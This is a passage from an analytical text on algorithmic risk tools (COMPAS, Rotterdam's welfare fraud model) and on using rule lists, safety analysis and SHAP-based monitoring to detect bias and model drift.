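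Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin's team had counted charges. When the team repeated the analysis with arrests, it found a somewhat clearer relation with criminal history, which weakens its earlier finding that the general score seemed to depend very little on that history. Each group of outsiders had guessed reasonably at a formula it could not see, and had probably got part of it wrong.

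Equivant says that agencies using COMPAS already have full access to its variables and logic, but defendants do not have that access. The company's *Response to ProPublica* rejects outright ProPublica's conclusion about racial bias, and *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a critique in a journal published by the federal courts, attributes that conclusion to faulty statistics. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends the regression and the 45% figure.

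### Short rules with the same accuracy

Instead of explaining the secret model, Rudin would replace it. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) presents CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the rule list with the lowest value of

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

and proves that no other list built from the same conditions does better. With λ set to 0.005, as in the COMPAS comparison, an extra rule has to correct more than 0.5% of the training cases to earn its place.

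On ProPublica's data, the CORELS lists predicted whether people would reoffend within two years, and were correct in 66.5% of test cases. COMPAS was correct in 66.0%, when medium and high scores are counted as predictions of a new crime. The difference is far smaller than the variation between test sets. Rudin and colleagues give one CORELS model in full. It predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else.

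CORELS learned its rules from actual arrests, without using COMPAS scores, so the rules are not a summary of COMPAS. TREPAN, by contrast, trained its trees on the predictions of the network it was explaining. Accuracy alone is also almost no guide to fidelity, which is how often the rules and COMPAS make the same prediction, because two models can be right equally often about different people. The rules are 66.5% accurate and COMPAS is 66.0% accurate, so they could agree in anywhere from 32.5% of cases, if they never make the same mistake, to 99.5%, if they make nearly all the same mistakes.

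The CORELS model predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, but Rudin and colleagues found several people in Broward County with long or serious criminal histories and very low COMPAS scores. They suspected mistakes in the data. A lawyer who used the CORELS rules to explain such a score to a client would be giving reasons for a high score when the actual score was low.

The comparison shows that a court gains little or no accuracy from COMPAS's secrecy, at least on this data set. It doesn't show that the rules are fair or suitable for sentencing. Their error rates differ by race much as those of COMPAS do. Rudin's team do not recommend the rules for use, but argue that people can criticise a rule they can read.

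### Models trained on an older generation

Both COMPAS and the CORELS rules weight youth heavily. Rudin and colleagues warn that the relation between age and crime has changed dramatically in many parts of the United States, so a formula based on the old relation may no longer be correct. In *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (2021), Neil, Sampson and Nagin suggested that even if COMPAS was well calibrated, a tool trained on one generation might not be calibrated for the next.

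In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) tested this with 1,057 people from a long-running study of Chicago neighbourhoods. They trained models on people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict who would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied them to people born in the mid-1990s. One model used six classic risk factors, such as sex, self-control and family poverty, and another used 35 features.

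To check calibration, they fitted a line through zero relating actual arrests to predicted probabilities. A slope of 1 means the predictions match actual arrest rates on average, and a slope of 0.53 means about 21 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 40% were arrested.

| | Six risk factors | 35 features |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, older group | 0.726 | 0.730 |
| AUC, younger group | 0.669 | 0.712 |
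| Calibration slope, older group | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Calibration slope, younger group | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Overprediction in younger group | 89% | 56% |

The AUC of the larger model barely fell, so anyone tracking only AUC would have missed an overprediction of more than half. The models overpredicted for Black, Latino and white participants alike. Real risk tools rely heavily on criminal records, so the researchers also used arrests at ages 17 and 18 to help predict arrests from 19 to 24. Adding these records helped, but the slopes for the younger group were still only 0.60 and 0.74.

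A lower base rate explains part of this. Major types of arrest in Chicago fell by at least two-thirds between the 1990s and recent years, and earlier work on the same data attributed the differences between generations about equally to behaviour and policing. But the relationship between risk factors and arrest also changed, which is concept drift, and correcting the base rate alone would not have fixed it. Having a caregiver who was a first-generation immigrant was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older group (coefficient −0.50) but a higher risk in the younger group (+0.45). When the researchers ranked the younger group with models trained on each generation, on average only 53% of the people in one model's top quarter were also in the other's.

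The study did not test COMPAS, and its participants were a cross-section of Chicago's young people, most of whom would never come before a sentencing judge. The researchers call for similar work on people already in the justice system. The error could also change direction, since many of the declines in arrests have since levelled off or reversed.

A correct rule list for the older model would have included the protective effect of an immigrant caregiver, and the list would have stayed the same after that effect reversed. As at the bank, retraining would have produced different rules, but only once the younger group's arrest records were available to count directly.

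The re-norming mentioned in the *Loomis* warning does not correct for a change in how often people with a given score are arrested again. Re-norming updates the reference group, so that a score of 9 again marks somebody near the top of the current population. If everyone's answers stay the same while arrests halve, the reference group stays the same too, and so does every score. A judge would still see a 9 and the words "high risk", although the chance of a new arrest had halved. Detecting the change requires outcome labels, which here are records of whether people were arrested again.

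### Risk scores after bail reform

Courts can also cause drift. In *Danger Ahead* (2018), Koepke and Robinson argue this about pretrial risk tools, which predict whether a released defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial. Bail reforms often come with help such as text-message reminders and transport to court, which should make people more likely to turn up. A tool trained on cases from before the reform still predicts the old failure rates, producing what Koepke and Robinson call "zombie predictions".

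Suppose that before a reform, 30 of every 100 released defendants with a previous missed court date missed another. Reminders then cut this to 20, but the tool still predicts 30%. If judges detain everyone with a predicted risk above 25%, they detain this whole group, and the court never finds out that the risk has fallen. The bank similarly lacked outcomes for the applicants it refused. A reform can also release people whom judges used to detain, and the old training data contain no pretrial outcomes for them.

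This is an argument about what is likely to happen, and the size of the error depends on how well the reminders work. A newly built tool does not necessarily escape it. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) reports that Northpointe designed a new pretrial assessment in 2018 for California's SB10, a law passed that year to replace money bail. No cases decided under the law existed yet for a developer to learn from. (Voters rejected it in 2020, before it took effect.)

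An accurate rule list would again have stayed the same. The rule "A previous missed court date raises the risk" could be true before and after the reform, but it doesn't show that the risk has fallen from 30% to 20%. A court clerk who read it and knew about the reminders might suspect that the risk had fallen. Checking is fairly easy, because a missed court date goes on record within weeks or months, while a two-year rearrest label takes two years. A court could compare predicted and actual failures to appear among released defendants every few months. If all judges followed the tool strictly, no one above the threshold would be released and counted, but in practice some judges release people whom others would detain.

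Few agencies seem to check this often. Montana and colleagues write that risk tools commonly go ten or even more than fifteen years between updates, and that New York City's pretrial tool, developed in 2003, was used without an update until 2020. More recently, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) revisits a tool that the New Mexico jail had last validated in 2020, and argues for continual revalidation because institutions and the people in them change. It tests whether COMPAS predicts misconduct inside the jail, so its results cannot show whether the scores are useful at sentencing.

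## Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

Between 2017 and 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which welfare recipients to investigate. Journalists obtained the model itself and could run any case through it, whereas outsiders could only imitate the COMPAS formula. The journalists never obtained the outcome labels, and for most recipients no labels existed.

### From the law to the home visit

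The Dutch Participation Act provides *bijstand*, a long-term benefit for people who can work but cannot find a job and are no longer entitled to unemployment insurance. Municipalities must re-examine recipients periodically, though no more than once every two years, to check that they still qualify. Rotterdam has about 30,000 recipients and used the model to choose some of them for re-examination. It chose others at random or because of tips or themed studies, such as one of all the young men on welfare in a particular neighbourhood.

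Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, by the journalists who obtained the model, describes a set of 500 small decision trees. Each tree tests up to nine conditions about a person and corrects some of the errors of the trees before it. The 315 inputs include age, gender, languages, neighbourhood and caseworkers' personal impressions, such as comments on physical appearance. The output is a score from 0 to 1. The training label was "fraud" or "no fraud", but "fraud" included accidental breaches of the rules, so "violation" is more accurate.

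*Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to reconstruct how the model's scores led to investigations. Caseworkers interviewed recipients and recorded the data. A research team ran and maintained the model, which it had built with the consultancy Accenture. A second team selected people for re-examination, and a third carried out the re-examinations. Some were checks of bank statements, and others were home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to benefit cuts or large repayment demands.

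The model accounted for 22% of fraud investigations in 2019. Lighthouse Reports writes that it selected an average of 1,000 people a year for investigation, but also that the city referred the top 10% of the model's ranking, which would be 3,000 people. The lower figure seems more likely, because according to Buszydlik and colleagues, purely random selection would reach each recipient about once every six years. That implies some 5,000 investigations a year, and 22% of 5,000 is 1,100. The model never officially left the pilot stage, and the city withdrew it in 2021.

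### What the auditors and journalists found

The first public account of the model was probably *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), a 2021 report by the city's court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam. The auditors found that nobody had clear responsibility for the whole system, that the city told recipients too little, and that it had not adequately justified its ethical choices. They also warned that an input used as a proxy for low literacy could bias the results, and that the city had done too little to prevent this. The city's executive accepted all six recommendations. Within days, a trade union and a civil rights group, FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), asked the city council to stop profiling residents until it was clear whether this was lawful. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2* reports that a later audit was much less critical.

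Lighthouse Reports (2023) sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries, and only Rotterdam handed over its code and model file. The city refused to release the training data but sent charts of each input, and the journalists found real training records in the charts' source code. They planned to delete these records after publication, and they released an artificial data set with similar patterns so that others could repeat their tests.

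To test an input, the journalists made copies of the training data that differed only in that input, then ran the model on each copy. For gender, they made everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other. This is nearly the same calculation as a partial dependence plot, so the best-known evidence against the model came from a kind of global explanation. People were about 2.2 times as likely to land in the top 10% of scores when the journalists set their Dutch to poor rather than good. In the real data, parents were over-represented in the top 10% by a factor of 1.7, but giving everyone one child produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the difference between parents and others therefore came from other traits that parents tend to share, such as past relationships.

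Rotterdam's code contained a script to check whether people of a given gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented in the top 10%. The city confirmed that it had not used the script, but also said it suspended the model after similar internal checks found bias it could not remove. This kind of check needs no outcome labels, so staff could have run it before anyone received a visit.

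The model was also only 50% more accurate than random selection, according to the city's evaluation. Random investigations found violations in about 21% of cases. If the 50% refers to that share, 1,000 investigations using the model would find about 315 violations instead of 210, and the other 685 people investigated would have done nothing wrong. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell looked at the model's ROC curve and called the model "essentially random guessing".

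### Labels only for people the city had investigated

The city could record a violation only if somebody looked for one. Its training data therefore estimated

P(violation | inputs, chosen for investigation)

while the city needed P(violation | inputs) for all 30,000 recipients. The two are equal only if, among people with the same inputs, those the city chose are no more or less likely to have broken a rule than the rest. This is true of a random draw but not of tips.

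In an invented example, 20% of women and 20% of men have broken a rule, tips are right half the time, and random checks find violations at the true rate. The city investigates 1,000 women, 600 after tips and 400 at random, and finds 380 violations (300 + 80). It also investigates 1,000 men, 100 after tips and 900 at random, and finds 230 (50 + 180). A model trained on these labels would learn to rate women as much riskier than men (38% against 23%). Lighthouse Reports describes the same mechanism and considers some bias of this kind very likely in Rotterdam.

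About half the people in the real training data had a violation, compared with 21% in the random sample. This alone would make the scores too high as probabilities, but it wouldn't affect who was investigated, because the city used only the ranking. The shortage of young people in the training data matters more. People under 27 made up about 7% of recipients, but the data included only 52 of them, when a representative data set of the same size would have included about 880. Age was by far the most important input, and younger people got higher scores.

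The same gap limits later checks. Investigating the people the model nominates shows which nominations were false alarms, but nobody finds out whether a low score was a mistake unless the city picks that person for another reason. (The bank has the opposite problem, since it has outcomes only for the people it approves.) A random sample would solve this, and Rotterdam had one, but the city combined the random cases with the others for training, and the journalists did not know which were which. *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, a student thesis that rebuilt the model, reduced the differences between groups by reweighting the data, but without real labels it could not establish whether the fairer version found violations any better.

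### How Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis works

Buszydlik and colleagues asked which of the system's dangers an explanation of the model could have removed. They used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step safety engineering method that treats an accident as a failure of control in a whole system, including its staff and rules.

1. *Define the losses and hazards.* A loss is an outcome that the people involved cannot accept. For a welfare algorithm, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) gives the example of wrongly denying someone benefits. A hazard, as *E-LENS* (2025) defines it, is a state in which no loss has happened yet but one could follow.
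2. *Map who controls what.* The map shows each person, team and machine, the actions by which they steer the process, and the feedback that tells them how it is going.
3. *Ask how each control action could go wrong.* Somebody may fail to take the action, take it at the wrong time, continue it for too long or too short a time, or take an action that is itself unsafe.
4. *Work out the scenarios.* The analysts trace how such a failure could come about and lead to a loss.

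In Rotterdam, three teams of staff and the model controlled the process of granting benefits to the right people, at the right time and in the right amounts. The researchers found five hazards in this process. In a step they added to the analysis themselves, they wrote down what an explanation method would have to achieve for each hazard, then asked whether any type of method could achieve it. They assumed that explanations would always be faithful and meaningful, so if these ideal explanations could not help, real ones could not either.

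### The five hazards

*Poor data.* The model used uninformative or inappropriate inputs, and its training data were biased. An independent advice commission had drawn up criteria for acceptable profiling, and several of the model's 50 most important inputs failed them, some because they were subjective. Buszydlik and colleagues argue that no explanation method can determine which inputs are legitimate, because that takes legal and expert judgement. There are also too many combinations to check. The model's 315 inputs form 49,455 possible pairs. Lighthouse Reports' profile of a struggling single mother combined about five inputs, and there are some 25 billion possible sets of five. The researchers concede only that explanations might prompt officials to think about the inputs. That may be slightly too pessimistic. A reviewer who sees age at the top of a list of inputs knows where to start,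 and counting the young people in the training data would then have exposed the gap.

The model's output included no reasons, so staff had little basis for objecting to a nomination. Of the hazards, misreading the output is the one that explanation methods address most directly, and Buszydlik and colleagues consider three kinds of global explanation. They call a surrogate model counterproductive because, as Rudin argues, it never matches the original completely. A partial dependence plot can cover only a few of the possible interactions. Showing staff typical and untypical cases may reveal vulnerable people who need special attention, but it doesn't explain the model's logic.

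Their objection to surrogates also applies to extracted rule lists, and it is stronger for Rotterdam's model because so few people are nominated. If the model nominates 1,000 of 30,000 people, the single rule "nominate nobody" matches its output in 96.7% of cases. Anyone extracting rules from such a model would have to measure fidelity separately for the nominated people.

Recipients would need a different kind of explanation. A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the inputs that would have led to a different result, such as two fewer missed appointments. When the researchers used a standard algorithm to generate counterfactuals for the Rotterdam model, some of them changed as many as 70 inputs.

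The city didn't tell recipients when a model had flagged them for investigation, and it is unclear whether the investigators knew. Explanation methods can't help people who don't know that a model was involved, because they have no reason to ask how it works.

Recipients depend on the city for their basic needs, so they may hesitate to complain, and warnings about harm arrive late or not at all. Buszydlik and colleagues see some value here in algorithmic recourse, which tells people what they can do to get a better result. Missed appointments were the model's third most important input, and recipients can usually attend their appointments, but they can't change their age. Recourse also suits fraud detection less well than lending, because someone who is hiding income can attend every appointment too.

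Some recipients were investigated several times while the model was in use, even though an investigation that finds nothing should make the city trust a person more. If people's circumstances stay the same, their scores do too. Somebody who always ranks near the top could be investigated every two years, the most often the law allows, instead of about every six. The researchers conclude that explanations cannot fix this and prefer a simple administrative rule, such as having staff check how often the city has already investigated each person on the list.

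They think explanations could reasonably mitigate only two of the five hazards, which appear to be misreading the output and late complaints. A readable model would not have removed the other three either, and they doubt that even a logistic regression would have been readable with 315 inputs.

### Drift and changes of use in Rotterdam

The five hazards include neither concept drift nor use outside the intended purpose, possibly because the researchers mapped only the system's daily operation. STPA can cover both. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI, reports that the method helps analysts account for changes in a system over time. Analysts using STPA also routinely check whether a control action continues for too long. None of the five hazards is of that type, though a model kept in service after the world has changed would be an obvious candidate.

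Suppose, hypothetically, that the city stops counting small gifts from relatives as reportable income. People with the same inputs would then break the rules less often, especially those whose families help them. The model would keep nominating them, and a rule list extracted from it would stay the same, as it did at the bank. Investigators would find fewer violations, but they might attribute that to bad luck or to recipients getting better at hiding violations.

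Rotterdam retrained its model every year, which gave it some protection against drift. The amount of protection depends on how long the city kept old cases in the training data. If the city added 5,000 new cases to the roughly 12,700 already there, 72% of the labels would still reflect the old rule on gifts. The new cases would also include people whom the previous model had nominated, so its output could influence the next model, as in predictive policing.

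Retraining also makes explanations outdated. Only 70% of the inputs were the same in the 2020–2021 model as in the 2017–2018 one, so a rule list from 2018 would have described a model the city no longer used. A new list would have differed from the old one, unlike at the bank, where the model stayed the same. But the city could not have determined from the rules whether the difference came from changes in recipients' behaviour, from the new inputs, or from more tips and fewer random checks that year.

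Buszydlik and colleagues suggest training the model on a different set of inputs each year, so that a second nomination would at least be for different reasons. This might spread the burden more fairly, but it would make drift harder to detect, because the model would change every year even if nothing else did.

They treat monitoring mainly as a question of who gets feedback and has the power to act on it, and they propose no statistical test for drift. The most useful test would probably have been to keep the random sample out of the training data and check each year whether high scorers in it had violations more often than everyone else. This requires a fairly large sample. Among 500 randomly chosen people, only 50 would be in the top tenth. If 32% of them had a violation, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, so the city could not be confident that the model was doing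 better than the 21% it would find by random selection. The city would have to pool several years of results or check more people, which would intrude on more people's lives.

The change of use is easier to see. The model was meant to suggest names for staff to filter. But the city based many re-examinations on its biased scores, and Buszydlik and colleagues infer that the model had considerable direct influence. If staff rarely remove a name from the list, the score in effect determines who is investigated. A pilot normally tests whether a model is good enough to rely on, but this one was behind more than a fifth of all investigations in 2019. The populations were also mismatched from the start, because the city trained the model on people it had already selected and then used it to rank everyone.

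This looks like gradual extension rather than deliberate misuse. In TU Delft's *How system safety can make Machine Learning systems safer*, the researcher Delfos describes the same tendency in fields such as aviation, where systems become riskier over time because efficiency takes priority over safety as long as there are no accidents. In welfare, accidents are also harder to notice because they affect one household at a time and the people affected seldom complain.

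As with the rental agency that bought the bank's scores, no global explanation would have revealed the change of use. The share of nominations that staff rejected and the share of investigations that started with the model would have been enough to reveal it. The 22% figure is of the second kind, and it became public only through the court of audit.

### How far to trust the safety analysis

Buszydlik and colleagues worked entirely from documents, and some of the connections in their map are assumptions. The city department declined an interview. Their five hazards are things that could have gone wrong, and they don't estimate how often any did. Lighthouse Reports documented some harm in interviews with more than a dozen people who had gone through fraud investigations, but no one has established how much of it would have happened anyway if random checks or tips had prompted the investigations.

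The count of two out of five therefore does not measure how useful explanations are. The hazards are not equally serious, and other analysts might have divided them differently, as the researchers acknowledge. If they had split the misreading of outputs into separate hazards for staff and recipients, explanations would have helped with three out of six. Secrecy about the selection is an organisational failure by definition, so it was bound to count as a hazard that explanations do not help with.

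There is good support for the more limited conclusion that some dangers arise outside the model's logic and cannot be removed by explaining that logic. One clear case is enough to establish this, and repeated investigations provide one. The conclusion doesn't depend on how things work inside a city department that the researchers could not visit.

Other research can fill in what documents leave out. In *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing (2026) studied Rotterdam's welfare system from the inside, covering both recipients and front-line staff. In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe applied system safety to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Because the harm in that case is certain, the analysis can work backwards from it. More such studies would be useful, because at the end of 2024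 the Dutch national register listed 28 algorithms for detecting welfare fraud.

### When explanations themselves do harm

Buszydlik's team assumed perfect explanations, but *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) is about the imperfect ones that people actually get. Its seventeen authors, some of whom develop explanation methods, list seven defects: an explanation can be unfaithful to the model, irrelevant, unstable, incoherent, unnecessary, too revealing or cherry-picked. These defects can lead to wrong or unfair decisions, breaches of privacy and manipulation, among other harms.

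Cherry-picking seems the most serious of these for a welfare office. One output can have several correct explanations, and the organisation chooses which to give. Martens and colleagues describe a bank that tells a rejected applicant to earn more and borrow less, but leaves out that being a man would also have been enough to get the loan. Rotterdam could have told a recipient that missed appointments raised her score, which might have been true, without mentioning her Dutch language skills. Detailed explanations can also help people who commit fraud avoid detection.

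They also distinguish "Why did the system deny me credit?" from "Why am I not creditworthy?" An explanation answers only the first question. A recipient who hears that her score was high because she is young and shares a flat learns how the model works, but may wrongly conclude that there was evidence against her.

Their examples are mostly invented, and they call for research into how often each defect occurs and how much damage it does. Their list has no entry for a model that has gone out of date. They use "unstable" to mean that two runs of a method on the same model and data give different explanations. An explanation of Rotterdam's model could have had none of the seven defects and still described a ranking that no longer found violations.

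### The case for explanations in public administration

A government that sends investigators to someone's home owes that person an explanation, unlike a shop that recommends products. Without one, the person cannot point out, for example, that a caseworker recorded her missed appointments wrongly, and an official has no grounds for overruling the model. Despite their warnings, Martens and colleagues count justifying individual decisions and revealing faulty reasoning among the main purposes of explanations. EU data protection law also gives people a right to information about automated decisions.

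Explanations were also more useful in Rotterdam than in the hospitals because Rotterdam had fraud labels only for the people it had investigated. The hospitals had sepsis labels for nearly every patient and could measure how well the Epic model worked. In Rotterdam, accuracy was hard to measure, and the model's inner workings were one of the few things that anyone could check for everybody. The auditors found the literacy problem and the journalists measured the effect of poor Dutch without needing to know who had committed fraud. The city later agreed that the model's language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background.

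For this purpose, the explanation has to reach someone outside the organisation that runs the model. Rotterdam's data scientists had a ranking of all 315 inputs, with age at the top, and the city still used the model for four years. Outsiders spent almost two years getting the material they needed to test it. The city has since adopted rules for its algorithms and revised them partly in response to the audit. In 2023 it told the journalists that it was designing a new model with "maximum transparency", but declined to share the details.

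## Experiments that compare explanations before and after drift

An explanation in an approval file describes a model on one sample of cases. Some researchers recompute explanations on every new batch of data and treat a difference as a warning. Most of these checks need no outcome labels, but if the model is fixed, they can react only to changes in the inputs. Experiments can test how reliably the checks detect these changes and whether the changes are related to a decline in the model's performance. Two recent papers seem to disagree on both points.

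### Shapley values

Both papers use SHAP, which calculates Shapley values. In game theory, these divide a joint gain fairly among the players. In a model, the players are the input features, and the gain is the difference between one case's score and the average score. The contribution of feature j is

Sⱼ = Σ (over every set T of features without j) [ |T|! × (p − |T| − 1)! / p! ] × [ val(T ∪ {j}) − val(T) ]

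Here p is the number of features and |T| is the number of features in T. The term val(T) is the average score of cases that share this case's values for the features in T, minus the average score of all cases. The second bracket is therefore the change in the expected score when somebody who already knows the features in T also learns feature j. The factorials give equal weight to every order in which somebody could learn the features.

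Two features can be ordered in only two ways. Suppose a bank's model has two yes-or-no inputs, low income and high debt. Half the applicants have low income, half have high debt, and the two are unrelated, so each row of this invented table covers a quarter of applicants.

| Applicant | Predicted risk of default | Contribution of income | Contribution of debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income and high debt | 30% | +7 | +9 |
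| Low income only | 10% | +5 | −9 |
| High debt only | 14% | −7 | +7 |
| Neither | 2% | −5 | −7 |

The average risk is 14%. For the applicant in the first row, learning the income first raises the expected risk from 14% to 20%, the average for people with low income. Learning it second raises the risk from 22%, the average for people with high debt, to 30%. Income's contribution is the average of these increases of 6 and 8 points, or 7 points. The same calculation gives debt 9 points, and the two contributions add up to 16 points, the difference between the applicant's 30% risk and the 14% average. A feature that the model ignores gets a contribution of zero if it is unrelated to the other features.

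### A classifier that tells old attributions from new ones

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, monitor the whole distribution of these contributions. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute the attributions for cases from the original period that played no part in training the model.
2. Compute the attributions for new cases, using the same model.
3. Mark the old attributions 0 and the new ones 1, and train a second classifier to tell them apart.
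4. Measure that classifier's AUC on cases it has not seen. A value near 0.5 means that it can't tell old from new. A higher value means that the model now arrives at its scores differently, and the classifier's own weights indicate which features are responsible.

The University of Stuttgart's *Unsupervised Model Monitoring through Explanation Shift*, a summary of the work, claims that monitoring changes in a model's explanations works better than monitoring its inputs or predictions, which it says produces too many false alarms and too many misses. Three experiments on artificial data illustrate how these errors arise.

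Checking each input separately misses changes in how inputs combine. Suppose the bank's next applicants either have both low income and high debt or have neither, in equal numbers. Half still have low income and half still have high debt, so separate checks find no change, even though two rows of the table are now empty. Mougan and colleagues created a milder version of this change by raising the correlation between two inputs from 0 to 0.2, with 50,000 cases before and after. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples of a single quantity, found no significant difference in either input (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60). For the attributions, the p-values were below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

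Monitoring the inputs can also cause false alarms. When the researchers shifted an input that had nothing to do with the outcome, the test on the inputs detected the shift, but the attributions and predictions stayed the same.

Monitoring a model's predictions misses changes in the inputs when they cancel out. One model added two inputs, the first between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. In the new data the ranges were swapped, so the totals had the same distribution as before while the attributions changed. The true outcome was still the sum of the two inputs, so the model remained as accurate as before, and retraining it because the attributions had changed would not have improved it.

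The main comparison measures how closely each warning signal follows the size of a shift. For the first column below, the researchers gradually raised the correlation between two artificial inputs. For the other two, they trained a model on US census records of white people, then added a growing share of people from a group absent from the training data. A value of 1 means that the signal rises in a straight line with the shift.

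| Signal | Artificial data | Census, logistic regression | Census, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation shift | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Distance between old and new predictions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ranking of features by attribution | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

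Explanation shift does well throughout the table, but its advantage is smaller than the claim suggests. On the census data, the plain test on inputs did as well, and a simple distance between predictions was close behind in every column. The correlations don't measure how early a signal would raise an alarm, or whether the model made more mistakes.

A more realistic test used a model trained on Californian data from 2014 to predict whether somebody earns over $50,000. Its attributions for California in 2018 were close to the original ones. Those for Puerto Rico differed most, mainly because of place of birth. An earlier version by Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) predicted long commutes instead, and the most important feature for Puerto Rico was citizenship. Which feature matters most depends on the model as well as the population, which is useful if the aim is to find out what a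 shift does to a particular model.

It also makes the alarm level hard to choose. In one set of tests on income data, the detector's AUC ranged from 0.52 to about 0.63, depending on the combination of model type and classifier type. A bank would have to find out what AUC is normal for its own combination.

The abstract of an earlier paper, also called *Explanation Shift*, presented the method as a better way to detect changes in predictive performance. The 2025 paper claims only that the method detects changes in the model's behaviour, and states that it cannot detect concept drift without labels. A developer with new labels can already count the old model's mistakes, but can also train a second model on the new outcomes and compare the two models' attributions. In one artificial example, this comparison revealed that the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed, even though the inputs,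 outcomes and predictions all had the same distributions as before.

### Top-ranked features and a refitted tree

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, are far less impressed with attributions. Their Framework for Model Monitoring and Observability combines SHAP values with a surrogate decision tree, a check for changes in the inputs, and an estimate of performance based on the model's confidence. An alert from any of these triggers an audit.

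They trained random forests and boosted trees on several data sets, including a US survey of household spending, German credit records and artificial data. Then they added random noise to the test inputs, or multiplied and shifted them. As an example of natural drift during COVID-19, they also compared the spending survey's 2020 data with a model trained on data from 2017 to 2019.

For each condition, the researchers listed the features with the largest average attributions, ignoring sign, before and after the drift. They did the same for a surrogate tree, refitted to the changed data. They compared the lists by the share of features in common and the share that kept their rank. For example, if one feature in a list of five is replaced, the two lists share four of six distinct features, a similarity of 67%.

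In Zafar and colleagues' experiment on artificial data, a random forest's AUC fell from 94.71 to 84.55 (out of 100), yet its five top features stayed in the same order. The researchers conclude that attributions can look stable while a model fails, and that a global surrogate is more sensitive. But the surrogate hardly changed in this condition either, replacing one of its five features and keeping the other four in place.

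The full results are more useful for comparing the two methods. There were 22 conditions, and the table sorts them by whether AUC fell by at least one point out of 100 from its baseline. (The one-point line is arbitrary.)

| Top five features changed in | AUC fell by a point or more (13 conditions) | AUC fell by less or not at all (9 conditions) |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate tree | 11 | 8 |
| Average attributions | 7 | 0 |

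The surrogate tree changed almost as often when the model's performance held steady as when it declined. On the spending survey, noise moved a random forest's AUC only from 87.00 to 86.99, but three of the surrogate's five features were replaced. The set of top five features by attribution stayed the same in nearly half of the real declines, but it changed only when AUC fell. If changes in order also count, the attributions changed in 9 of the 13 conditions with real declines and 4 of the 9 without, and the surrogate changed in all 22.

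The size of the change in the surrogate isn't a reliable guide to the model's loss of performance either. On the artificial data, one kind of noise lowered the random forest's AUC by ten points and changed one of the surrogate's five features. Another kind lowered it by four points and changed all five.

FMMO's stated purpose is to detect changes in the inputs, and it raised an alert in all 22 conditions, each of which included such a change. Without a condition that had no drift, nobody can calculate its false alarm rate, and a program that always raised an alert would have achieved the same result. Small decision trees often change when fitted to a new sample, even if nothing else is different. The obvious control would be to compare two surrogates fitted to separate samples from the original period. Zafar and colleagues accept that they need such negative tests and that their approach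 risks alert fatigue. Some figures also need checking, since one of the reported similarities, 55.56%, is impossible for two lists of five features.

The paper describes the noise as covariate drift, but the noise changed P(Y|X) as well as P(X) because the experiment kept the original outcome labels. If noise changes a 25-year-old's recorded age to 40, the person still has the outcome of a 25-year-old, so a recorded age of 40 no longer predicts the same outcomes. A broken sensor would have the same effect. The change in P(Y|X) probably accounts for part of the lost accuracy, and attributions cannot reveal that part.

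### The false positives in the COMPAS data

Zafar and colleagues also trained their own random forest on the COMPAS records, so this experiment doesn't test the commercial score that judges saw. They altered the recorded age and race.

| | Protected group, before | Protected group, after | Privileged group, before | Privileged group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 37.84% | 70.39% | 10.17% | 36.17% |
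| Accuracy | 63.93% | 59.78% | 67.98% | 63.63% |

The model became much worse for both groups. The paper stresses that the false positive rate rose more in the protected group, by about 33 percentage points, compared with 26 in the privileged group. That is correct, but the privileged group's rate rose more in relative terms, to over three times its earlier level.

Age was not among the top five attributions before or after the change, but it was among the surrogate's top five before the change and dropped out afterwards. An auditor who noticed this might have investigated age, but neither explanation could have shown that false positives had nearly doubled in the protected group, because counting false positives requires outcome labels. FMMO doesn't monitor false positive rates, and the researchers calculated them only afterwards to measure the damage.

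The share of people flagged is a much simpler figure, and it would have been a strong hint of the drift. Accuracy fell by only about four points in each group while false positives rose steeply, so the model must also have flagged more of the people who did reoffend. The total share flagged therefore rose sharply, and anyone could have counted it without labels, as with the sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020. With weaker noise, the protected group's false positive rate rose to only 44.50%, and the change in the share flagged would have been harder to notice. A test on age alone failed to detect that weaker drift.

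### Why both results can hold

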